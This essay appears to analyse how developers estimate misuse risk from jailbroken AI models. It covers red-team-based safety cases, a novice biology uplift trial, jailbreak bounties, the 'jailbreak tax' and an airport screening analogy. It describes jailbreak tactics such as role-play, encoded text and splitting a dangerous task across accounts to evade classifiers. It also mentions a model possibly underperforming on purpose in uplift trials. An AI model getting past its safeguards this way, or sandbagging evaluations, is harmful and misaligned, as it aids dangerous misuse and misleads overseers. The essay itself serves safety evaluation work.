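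Differences in difficulty between the questions instead lower the chance that anyone gets all ten answers. If nine questions each have a two-thirds chance of a detailed answer and the tenth has no chance, the average is again 60%, but nobody gets all ten. Such differences are realistic, because some questions in Anthropic's first bounty were much harder than others. An average success rate hides differences between attackers and between questions, so a developer estimating the risk needs to know which attackers succeeded on which questions.

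### A safety case built on attackers' time

The step model compares a guarded assistant with an unguarded one, but doesn't estimate how many people would try to cause harm or how much harm they would do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to include both. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system's risk is below some limit. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical developer and novice attackers with less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works for more than two weeks toward large-scale harm.

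The central idea is that safeguards slow attackers down. Specialists write a representative set of dangerous requests, and red-teamers try to get the assistant to fulfill them despite its safeguards. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards.

The developer measures account bans separately, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. It leaves their accounts open, tells them when they would have lost one, and adds a time penalty. A second red team determines the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks for new accounts. The developer then combines the results into a smooth curve and extends it beyond the data.

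The next step converts lost time into a lower chance of success:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests fulfilled, Q is the number an attacker would make per day with an unguarded assistant, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get past the safeguards. Suppose an attacker needs 100 requests and makes 5 a day, which takes 20 days with an unguarded assistant. If the safeguards add 30 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success on day 50. The safeguards reduce risk because some attackers will have given up by then.

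The expected harm per year is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The number of attempts per year is a, and D is the damage from a successful one. The integral averages the chance of success, p(t), over the different lengths of time that attackers are willing to spend, f(t). The developer calculates R for the guarded assistant and subtracts the risk in a world with no assistant at all. (The paper's printed formula for that world uses the success curve for the unguarded assistant, which appears to be a slip.)

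In a hypothetical example, ten people a year attempt an attack. Each has a 10% chance of success if they persist for 60 days with an unguarded assistant, or 120 days with a guarded one. If 30% would last 60 days and 5% would last 120, safeguards reduce the expected number of successes from 0.3 a year to 0.05. If there would have been 0.02 successes a year without any assistant, the guarded assistant adds 0.03 a year.

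Now suppose that 20% of attackers would last 120 days. The expected number of successes becomes 0.2, and the assistant adds 0.18, six times as much as before. The whole increase comes from changing the guess about attackers' patience, since the red team's result is the same in both cases.

Most of the inputs are estimates of this kind:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts per year | Expert judgment |
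| Time attackers are willing to spend | Expert judgment |
| Damage from a successful attempt | Expert judgment |
| Chance of success without an assistant | Expert judgment |
| Chance of success with an unguarded assistant | Expert judgment informed by capability tests |
| Requests made per day | Expert judgment informed by capability tests |
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Red-team measurements, adjusted and extrapolated |

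Staged attacks supply only the last of these seven inputs, and even that one involves judgment. Experts have to allow for illegal ways of getting around bans, which a red team can't try, and somebody has to decide how to extend the curve.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledged that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argued that a developer can choose cautious versions of all of them. One false assumption is that attempts are independent, which fails if someone publishes a jailbreak that helps many attackers at once. Another is that safeguards affect only the time an attempt takes. A jailbreak can also make the answers worse, as Anthropic found when two attacks sharply lowered Claude's scores on science questions. Ignoring this effect is cautious because it makes the model overstate the risk.

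The safety case also sets requirements for the red team that many campaigns don't meet. Red team members should be better at breaking safeguards than the average novice attacker, have at least the same resources, and own no shares in the developer. Contractors receive a bonus for increasing the estimated risk, and the developer drops those who perform much worse than their colleagues. These rules are meant to make the estimate err towards overstating the risk, because a red team that is bored or has a conflict of interest would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

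To account for published jailbreaks, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of the safeguards. In their example, the yearly risk took three months to exceed the limit because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. A developer that had committed to fixing such problems within a month would therefore have been fast enough. The three-month figure depends entirely on the example's inputs. Clymer and colleagues say this kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm, which would rule it out for the poisoner who needs a single answer.

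Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but argue that it is generally better than no model. That seems right if developers use it to find out which inputs matter most. A single risk figure from it deserves much less trust, because a developer that wants to release an AI system can get an acceptably low number by adjusting guesses that nobody can check.

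Some later work distinguishes more carefully between what it measures and real harm. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), which evaluates safeguards on biology assistants, uses "uplift" only for changes in benchmark results. It lists real-world outcomes as unmeasured and makes no claim that the safeguards reduce biological risk. The data can support this limited result, but a safety case needs a stronger one.

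### What novices achieved in a laboratory

Experiments can supplement expert judgment about how likely a novice is to succeed with or without an unguarded assistant. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested something close to this. The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

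The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used as a research tool. Of the 77 people with access to the models, 4 completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

About 95% of these participants failed to finish the laboratory work, even though they did not need a jailbreak. A red team measures only whether someone can get answers from a model, which does not show whether they could complete the work. Models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

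The models may still have helped participants in the trial. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with the models, compared with 55.3% without. Participants with the models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

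Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to the AI models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than their planned result. The main comparison was also too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. If the AI models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

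The results offer a rare check on expert judgment. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with the models and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks. They overestimated success with the models about fivefold. A safety case based on their forecasts would have overstated the danger. That is safer than understating it, but experts may not err in the same direction next time.

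The trial also casts doubt on the numbers in Anthropic's step model. If people with detailed help had a 95% chance of completing each step, the three core tasks would have to involve nearly 60 steps to produce the 5.2% completion rate. The model's 5% chance per step without adequate help looks too low, because it implies that only one person in 8,000 would complete even three steps, whereas 5 of 76 people completed three whole tasks using the internet. The steps in making a weapon may be harder than these tasks, but the model leaves out what people can learn elsewhere, so it exaggerates how much a safeguard can prevent.

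A safeguard can at most remove the advantage the unguarded model provides. If that advantage is a factor of 1.42, a perfect safeguard would lower the chance of success on a typical task by about 30% (1 − 1/1.42). At the upper end of the interval, the reduction would be about 62%. These reductions are worthwhile, but far smaller than the 100,000-fold reduction for a 50-step process, even if the advantage builds up over several tasks.

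None of these percentages applies directly to a real attack. Hong and colleagues made success easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the work and not asking anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. But participants could work only during the sessions, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for help. A determined attacker might use the models better and work for longer than eight weeks.

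The models are also more than a year old. Participants used systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as a worst-case estimate for newer models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reviews evidence on later models and describes large gains in access to information, but low and uncertain gains in completing the whole chain of work. It also notes that a model might recognize an uplift trial and underperform, so the trial would underestimate how much it can help. To use laboratory evidence in a safety case for a current model, a developer would have to repeat the trial with that model.

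## How staged attackers differ from real ones

Using bounties and red teams to estimate risk means assuming that people paid to attack a safeguard behave like people who want a weapon. Where the two groups differ, a test can be too harsh, making the safeguard look weaker than it would be against real attackers, or too lenient, making it look stronger.

| | Staged attacker | Real attacker | Effect on the test |
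|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Usually good at jailbreaking | Anyone from a beginner to a government team | Too harsh for beginners, too lenient for government teams |
| Time | About 26 hours on average in Anthropic's first bounty | Possibly months or years | Too lenient for persistent attackers |
| Money | A capped prize, at most $35,000 in Anthropic's bounties | Anything from pocket money to a state budget | Too lenient for well-funded groups |
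| Goal | Answers that pass a grader | A working weapon | Either |
| Feedback | Learns which answers passed | Has to try the answers out | Too harsh |
| Fear of detection | None | Bans, investigation, arrest | Too harsh |
| Need for correct answers | None | Very high | Too harsh |

### Skill, time and money

Anthropic's first bounty drew university professors, other academics, professional red-teamers and motivated newcomers, according to Sharma and colleagues. Most were probably much better at jailbreaking than the average would-be poisoner. A developer worried mainly about beginners still needs to know what experts can do, because a beginner who copies a jailbreak that an expert posted online does as well as the expert until the developer blocks it.

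A state weapons program might be more skilled than every bounty participant, but it won't enter a contest that requires it to hand over its methods. Staged tests therefore underestimate what such groups could do. This matters less for a government with trained scientists, which has the least to gain from a chatbot's answers. A group with money and patience but no scientists is more worrying, because it could hire someone to break the safeguard and then rely on the model for the science. Experts with automated tools have already found universal jailbreaks in a system where bounty participants failed to find any.

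Someone who worked full time for two months would put in about 320 hours, 12 times the average for participants in the first bounty. But together the participants put in thousands of hours, and there were many of them with different ideas. A bounty's participants probably search more widely as a group than a lone attacker would, but give up sooner on any one idea.

Capped prizes also limit what people will spend. A participant with a small chance of winning $35,000 has little reason to spend $100,000 on computing power, although a well-funded group of real attackers might. A prize also doesn't attract someone who wants to use the jailbreak. Anthropic had to screen applicants for ethical judgment, so it tried to exclude the kind of people the safeguard is supposed to stop.

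### Preset questions and a grader to fool

Some well-known universal jailbreaks don't hide the harmful purpose and still work on models without classifiers. Sharma and colleagues noticed that none of the successful attacks in the first bounty used these jailbreaks, and believed that participants had mostly exploited the grading instead. If so, counting these successes makes the test too harsh, because a real attacker has no grader to exploit.

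Preset questions can make a jailbreak bounty too lenient on the classifiers it tests. If the classifiers block three of a participant's ten questions, the attack doesn't count as universal and earns less money. A real attacker in the same position can look for the three missing answers in a textbook, ask a different model or choose a method that doesn't need them.

Developers also pick questions they consider safe to share, which could bias the results in either direction. Leaving the most dangerous questions untested could make the safeguards look stronger than they are. But milder questions look more like ordinary science, so a classifier may be less likely to block them than blatant requests for the worst information, and the safeguards would then look too weak. To find out which, a developer would have to test the worst questions itself or give them to a few trusted experts.

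Sharma and colleagues also pointed out that they had tested only a chatbot with preset questions. A classifier might do better or worse when a model is running software or working through a long task on its own.

### Feedback and freedom to fail

Anthropic's participants knew how the classifiers worked and which of their answers had passed. Cunningham and colleagues found that participants became considerably more efficient when later campaigns added sample questions and rubrics. Real attackers rarely get such help, so the tests are too harsh in this respect.

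Participants also risked nothing when the classifiers blocked them. In the last of Anthropic's four later campaigns, Cunningham and colleagues counted about 198,000 queries from people whom the classifiers blocked more than 5% of the time. So the classifiers blocked this group at least 9,900 times, and its members could keep trying.

If a company bans an account after ten blocks and blocks 5% of queries, an account lasts about 200 queries, so making 198,000 queries would use up nearly 1,000 accounts. An attacker who prepared each attempt carefully would need far fewer accounts, but would still have to work more slowly than a bounty participant. Some people may also never try because they fear leaving evidence, and no bounty can measure how many.

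### What a jailbreak does to the answers

Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse. A model that has to decode a disguised question, and perhaps disguise its reply, tends to make more mistakes in the answer itself.

This loss is hard to measure on dangerous questions because grading bomb instructions takes expertise. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured it on harmless questions instead. They trained or instructed models to refuse subjects such as math, jailbroke them, and graded the answers. They also reworded math problems to be about bombs and other harmful things, so that a model's ordinary safety training would make it refuse. To check that the rewording had not spoiled the problems, they reworded them again to be about things like unicorns, and kept only those the model still solved.

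They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of a model's accuracy that an attack destroys:

Jailbreak tax = (accuracy without the attack − accuracy with it) ÷ accuracy without the attack

The calculation includes only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't count as bad answers. Nikolić and colleagues tried eight attacks, mostly on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The tax reached 92% on math for one attack and was close to zero for others, even among attacks that prevented refusals about equally well. A success rate based only on refusals would not have shown this difference.

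The tax also differed between the two attacks that Anthropic tried on Claude Opus 4. One lowered the model's score on the GPQA Diamond science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, a tax of 56% by this formula, and the other lowered it to 49%, a tax of 34%.

A bounty participant can accept mistakes in an answer more easily than someone who has to act on it, because a step with a mistake may still earn credit under a rubric. In this respect, bounties are too harsh on safeguards, because they count some answers that would fail in practice.

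Cunningham and colleagues warned that attackers could probably find jailbreaks that reduce a model's capabilities less. Four months later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, showed how far that loss had already shrunk. The paper tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of harmless science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7% when set to reason for as long as possible.

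Part of the reason is that stronger models are better at reading disguised questions. In transcripts from three of the models, Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy closely tracked how well the model decoded the question, and that Opus 4.5 could decode some disguises that Haiku 4.5 could not. A safeguard that seems to benefit from a large jailbreak tax today may therefore lose that benefit when the developer releases a better model.

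The average also includes many attacks that Anthropic's current classifiers would stop. Some of the attacks that still get through reduce the model's accuracy by about a third, but the strongest, an automated attack from AISI, reduces it by less than 5%. Zhu and colleagues concluded that developers should not count on a meaningful loss of ability when they argue that a model is safe to release.

That advice is sensible, but the loss may be larger in practice than their averages suggest. They asked each question set in ten ways, such as by requesting an explanation first or asking the model to criticize its own answer, and reported the best result for each jailbreak. No single way was best for more than a fifth of the jailbreaks, and a real attacker without the correct answers wouldn't know which one to choose.

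The loss was also greater for work that required reasoning, averaging 21.8% across all the models on GPQA Diamond, compared with 12.0% on a test that depends mostly on recalling facts. In a preliminary test of a longer autonomous task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average. The tests covered only Claude models, and Zhu and colleagues assumed that losses on harmless biology questions would resemble losses on dangerous ones.

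Even a small loss can matter to someone who needs many correct answers. Suppose an attacker needs ten, can't spot mistakes, and would get each one right 90% of the time from an unguarded model. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are right is:

- Without a jailbreak tax: 0.9^10 ≈ 35%
- With a tax of 7.7%: 0.831^10 ≈ 16%
- With a tax of 33.1%: 0.602^10 ≈ 0.6%

The smaller tax halves the attacker's chances, which helps but is far too little to replace a working safeguard. With the larger one, the attacker would almost certainly fail unless they could check the answers some other way.

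### Jailbreaks from users and from researchers

Besides bounties and experts, researchers can draw attacks from ordinary users, who try to jailbreak chatbots without being asked. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), Jiang, Rao and colleagues searched logs of real conversations and grouped the jailbreak tactics they found into about 5,700 clusters.

Users who jailbreak models tend to use different methods from bounty participants. Zhu and colleagues note that role-play, in which the user gives the model a character to act out, dominates collections of jailbreaks gathered from users. By contrast, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks in their own collection hid text in some kind of code. Of the 28, 15 came from participants in Anthropic's bounty, five from expert red teams, and most of the rest from published research.

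The safeguards probably explain much of this difference. Most users in the older collections faced only a model's refusal training, and a fictional character may have been enough to get past it. Bounty participants also faced classifiers that detect dangerous content, so they had more reason to hide it. A real attacker today would face the same classifiers, so the older jailbreaks are a poor guide to what that attacker would try, even though real users wrote them.

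Users' motives also differ. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot for fun, or to write an explicit story, may be satisfied with any answer. A person planning an attack needs accurate answers and, unlike the casual user, has a strong reason to keep the method secret. Public collections of jailbreaks will therefore overrepresent methods that people enjoyed sharing.

The rapid-response method of repairing safeguards works best if well-meaning and malicious jailbreakers use similar techniques. Developers could test this directly by comparing bounty submissions with jailbreaks from confirmed weapons plots, but there are hardly any of those. A weaker test would use jailbreaks from accounts they have banned for other serious abuse, such as fraud. Those users at least stood to benefit from a correct answer and faced consequences if caught.

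### Misuse without a universal jailbreak

A person may get dangerous help without a jailbreak. Hundreds of ChatGPT users reportedly asked about poisons and biological weapons, and some received detailed answers. A bounty for universal jailbreaks gives people little reason to look for such lapses, because a single plain question that sometimes works earns little or nothing. Developers can look for them more cheaply by asking a model thousands of direct questions, many times each, though they still have to guess how real people would phrase them.

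Harmless-looking questions are a harder problem. Sharma and colleagues report that some participants in the first bounty broke a dangerous task into parts that seemed innocent, but to get paid they still had to produce answers to the preset questions. A real attacker could collect ordinary facts and put them together outside the chatbot. If the attacker spread the questions across several accounts, no single account would contain anything a classifier should block.

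Blocking each of those questions would mean refusing ordinary students and chemists. A developer could instead look for patterns across accounts, but it would need examples of such patterns, which are even scarcer than examples of single dangerous requests. But the attacker has to know which facts matter and how they fit together, and a beginner usually doesn't. This method mainly helps people with some training fill gaps in their knowledge.

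Bounties on commercial chatbots also reveal nothing about attackers who remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. A commercial model's safeguards matter only to the extent that the model can do things the best open-weight model can't.

The jailbreak tax, meaning the ability a model loses when it is jailbroken, can be small enough that breaking the best model is worthwhile for an attacker even when a slightly weaker one is freely available. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 outscored an ordinary Sonnet 4.5 on all five sets of questions and came within a few percentage points of an ordinary Opus 4.5 on four of them. If a jailbreak destroyed half of a leading model's ability, an attacker might do better with a weaker model that has no safeguards.

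### Fake bombs at the airport

Airport security has dealt with a similar shortage of real attacks for years, since almost no passenger carries a bomb. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The security officer examining the image, known as a screener, either notices the threat or misses it, and gets feedback. The system records the hit rate, which is the share of inserted threats that the screener catches. At many airports, European Union rules require screeners with low hit rates to retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

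The inserted images are partly meant to counter people's tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. In laboratory tests with baggage X-rays, people missed 20% of targets when half of the bags contained one, but 46% when only one bag in 50 did. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found it in security officers too.

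Real threats are much rarer than one bag in 50. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport screening. Each tenfold drop in an item's frequency reduced detection by about the same amount, and players did extremely badly on the rarest items. The players were not professional screeners and faced no real consequences for missing a pretend bomb, but few other studies could include enough searches to test such rare targets.

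People miss rare targets mainly because they require more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of visual search experiments, found this shift consistently, but did not find a consistent drop in people's ability to tell targets from harmless objects. The equivalent in a classifier would be a higher threshold with the same AUROC. Searchers also look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

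Evidence is mixed on whether showing people more targets improves detection. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of experiments that tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only one raised the detection of rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. It placed short bursts of frequent targets with feedback between long stretches of rare targets without feedback. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted test cases were no better at improving breast cancer detection than having each image screened twice.

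Feedback alone may do harm. The meta-analysis found a larger shift when people received feedback after every image. This is probably because nearly all the feedback confirms that a bag was harmless, so people learn to expect harmless bags. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of people checking for fake IDs, found no support for using feedback to reduce missed fakes.

### How well the fake threats measure detection

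Threat image projection is also a measuring tool, and its weaknesses resemble those of synthetic attacks. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 images from its X-ray machines. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. In some, the software had put a threat where it couldn't physically fit, such as partly inside the heel of a shoe. In others, the threat was somewhere a terrorist wouldn't leave it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

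Screeners found 65% of the images unrealistic when the software inserted threats among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it inserted them in bags. A cluttered bag has more places where a bomb would look believable. Developers could similarly insert synthetic attacks into long, realistic conversations instead of writing short conversations from scratch.

The airport's screeners had caught 88% of inserted threats, and Riz à Porta and colleagues thought this probably overstated how many real ones they would catch. The unrealistic images can explain only part of any overstatement. Even if screeners had caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the rest to reach 88% overall:

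(0.88 − 0.34) ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.82

Results can be very different when people deliberately try to smuggle something through a checkpoint. Airport security failed to stop 95% of dangerous items in a 2015 internal test by the US Department of Homeland Security, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. The 88% figure could still be right, since it comes from a different country and the American test measured whether items got past security, not just whether someone spotted them in an X-ray. Still, the contrast should worry a developer whose classifier does well on synthetic attacks but has never faced a determined human.

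The hit rate is more useful for comparing screeners. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that people who catch more inserted threats also do better on a separate certification test. Synthetic attacks are likewise more useful for comparing classifiers than for predicting how well a given classifier will do against real attackers.

### Where classifiers are unlike screeners

A classifier's threshold stays where the developer set it, even after a million harmless messages, so regular fake attacks aren't needed to keep it sensitive. They might help the people who review its flags, however. Reviewers may see thousands of false alarms for every real attempt, and people are worst at finding targets when they are rare. Slipping synthetic attacks into their queue would at least show how many they miss, although a second reviewer might improve detection more.

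Developers also get lopsided feedback on where to set the threshold for blocking. Users complain right away when their questions are blocked, but nobody reports an attack that the classifier missed. A developer that listened only to complaints would keep raising the threshold. Bounties and red teams help correct this by showing developers some of the attacks that get through.

The biggest difference is how many attempts an attacker gets. A smuggler who faces an 88% chance of detection has a 12% chance of getting through, and failure probably means arrest. Someone attacking a chatbot with the same odds on each attempt would have about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.88^10), provided they weren't banned first. They could also change the attack after every failure, while the smuggler still has to carry an object that looks like a gun or a bomb on an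 X-ray.
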